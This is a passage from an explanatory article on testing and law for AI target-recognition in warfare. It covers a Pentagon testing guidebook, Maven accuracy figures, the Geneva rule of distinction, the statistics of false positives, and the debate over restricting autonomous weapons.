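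The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, testing the training data as well as the model, and writing requirements that a practical test can check. For example, a requirement could specify a detection rate for a stated distance, angle and type of weather, rather than "recognise tanks in all conditions". It also recommends formal methods such as verification, which suit a narrow requirement like never firing outside a marked area better than a requirement to recognise camouflaged vehicles.

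The guidebook also aims for calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on a system only as much as its performance justifies. If a recogniser shows 90% confidence but is right 25% of the time, an operator will trust it far too much. The first release leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later versions.

The effect of such advice depends on who is available to follow it. In August 2026, Steckler warned against gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity and called for more investment in test environments. Earlier in the year, Military Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the military's centre for protecting civilians by about 90%. The team that assesses civilian casualties in the Middle East went from ten people to one. Around the same time, according to Reuters, a Pentagon memo called for all branches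 of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September.

### What the law needs from accuracy

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the basic rule of distinction.

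The law sets no percentage that a recogniser must reach. The share of targets it finds matters to a commander, but the danger to civilians depends on how many civilian objects it flags where the army uses it. Testers would need to measure this with the buses, tractors and ambulances found there, in realistic proportions. Showing with 95% confidence that a recogniser wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of civilian objects takes about 30,000 independent examples, even if it flags none of them, and many images from a few places would count for much less.

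The rule about doubt also requires a system to detect when it might be wrong. The recogniser in Simpson's account would have given its operators little reason for doubt, because its confidence was high in the new conditions too. The risk of error is especially high for an unfamiliar civilian vehicle if the software can only choose among the vehicles it was trained to recognise.

Recognizing objects accurately would still not be enough to satisfy the law. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, but may look much like one who is still fighting. A pickup truck may carry a family or a mortar crew. To judge these cases, an attacker has to understand what people are doing, which is a different task from telling 40 types of vehicle apart.

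### Would restrictions or better weapons prevent more errors?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that weapons that use modern AI need their own rules. No binding standards govern how countries design, test or deploy these weapons. The researchers propose stricter oversight for any system that helps decide on the use of lethal force and depends on machine learning with risks such as failure in unfamiliar environments. This would include software that only advises a commander. They consider labels such as "human in the loop" a poor guide because some weapons can switch between waiting for human approval and attacking on their own.

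Some humanitarian campaigners want to go further, by banning autonomous weapons or requiring strict human control of every attack. The evidence on distribution shift gives them a strong argument. Nobody can test a weapon against every change an opponent will make, and, as with driverless cars, a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of drones at once.

Supporters of military AI reply that people make many mistakes too. In the Maven comparison, human analysts were wrong about 16% of objects. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't act from fear or anger and can hold their fire even when they risk being destroyed. Two retired American generals, Joseph Votel and David Deptula, take a more limited position in interviews with Task & Purpose. Votel supports using AI to help select targets, because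 it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can. Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports decisions to attack and AI that controls them.

The two sides could agree on an experiment in which analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using software judge the same recent images from places absent from the training data. The images would include many civilian objects, and the testers would report errors separately for each kind of terrain, weather and viewing angle. The published Maven figures fall well short of this. They show that analysts did better overall, but not whether analysts with Maven did better than analysts without it.

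Reliability may well differ between uses. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage. Software that protects a ship from incoming missiles on the open sea handles a fairly narrow range of objects, with few civilians nearby, so tests can cover much of what it will encounter, although opponents can still change their missiles. A drone that hunts for camouflaged vehicles in a town must handle rare targets, many civilians and an opponent trying to look like something else. GovAI expects armies to use less reliable autonomous systems anyway, especially for tasks that don't involve killing and in places without civilians or friendly troops.
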